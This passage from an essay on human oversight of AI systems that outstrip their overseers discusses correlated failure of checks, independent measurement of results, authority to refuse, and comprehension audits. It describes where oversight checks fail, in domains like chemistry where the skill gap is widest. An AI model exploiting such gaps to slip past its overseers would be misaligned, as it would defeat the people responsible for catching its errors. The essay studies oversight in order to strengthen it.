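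Part of this conclusion follows from Rost's definition of a "radical" gap as one in which the overseer can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the usual checks. He also considers a single system that far exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect. With an uneven system, the checks could fail together in chemistry and still work in accounting. The argument is still a useful warning against judging protection by the number of safeguards, since three committees that all rely on the same chemist provide little more protection than the chemist alone.

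### Which abilities should an overseer keep?

An overseer can't stay expert in everything, and which skills it should improve depends on where faults occur. In the opening example, gaining 200 points of skill in accounting raises the overseer's chance of success there from 50% to 76%, while the same gain in chemistry raises it only from 3% to 9%. If faults are spread evenly, the overseer should improve where it is already competitive. If they are concentrated in chemistry, neither skill in accounting nor a small improvement in chemistry helps much.

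The most valuable ability for the overseer to keep is therefore measuring results without relying on the system. A laboratory can test whether a product is pure even if nobody there could have designed the reaction, and legislators can see whether inflation is on target without knowing how to set interest rates. These checks depend much less on the gap in skill, and their results are hard to fake if the overseer controls the measurements. But they come too late when harm is irreversible or takes decades to appear. In those cases the overseer has to understand the plan beforehand or block it.

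Refusing requires authority as well as the ability to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, which Bowman's most confident participants often failed to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to act, and warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They recommend dividing the work where necessary. In a hospital, for example, a senior radiologist might review individual diagnoses while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy.

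*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers at AI companies who leave the hands-on work to AI may lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems that they need to spot errors. Automation could instead give researchers more time for oversight, but companies might use that time to develop AI faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well people still understand the work. It found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so human understanding matters more in the meantime.

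Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies assess how well their oversight has worked, including how often AI errors got past human reviewers. These assessments should report each domain separately, because an average success rate of 34% can hide a rate of 3% in chemistry.
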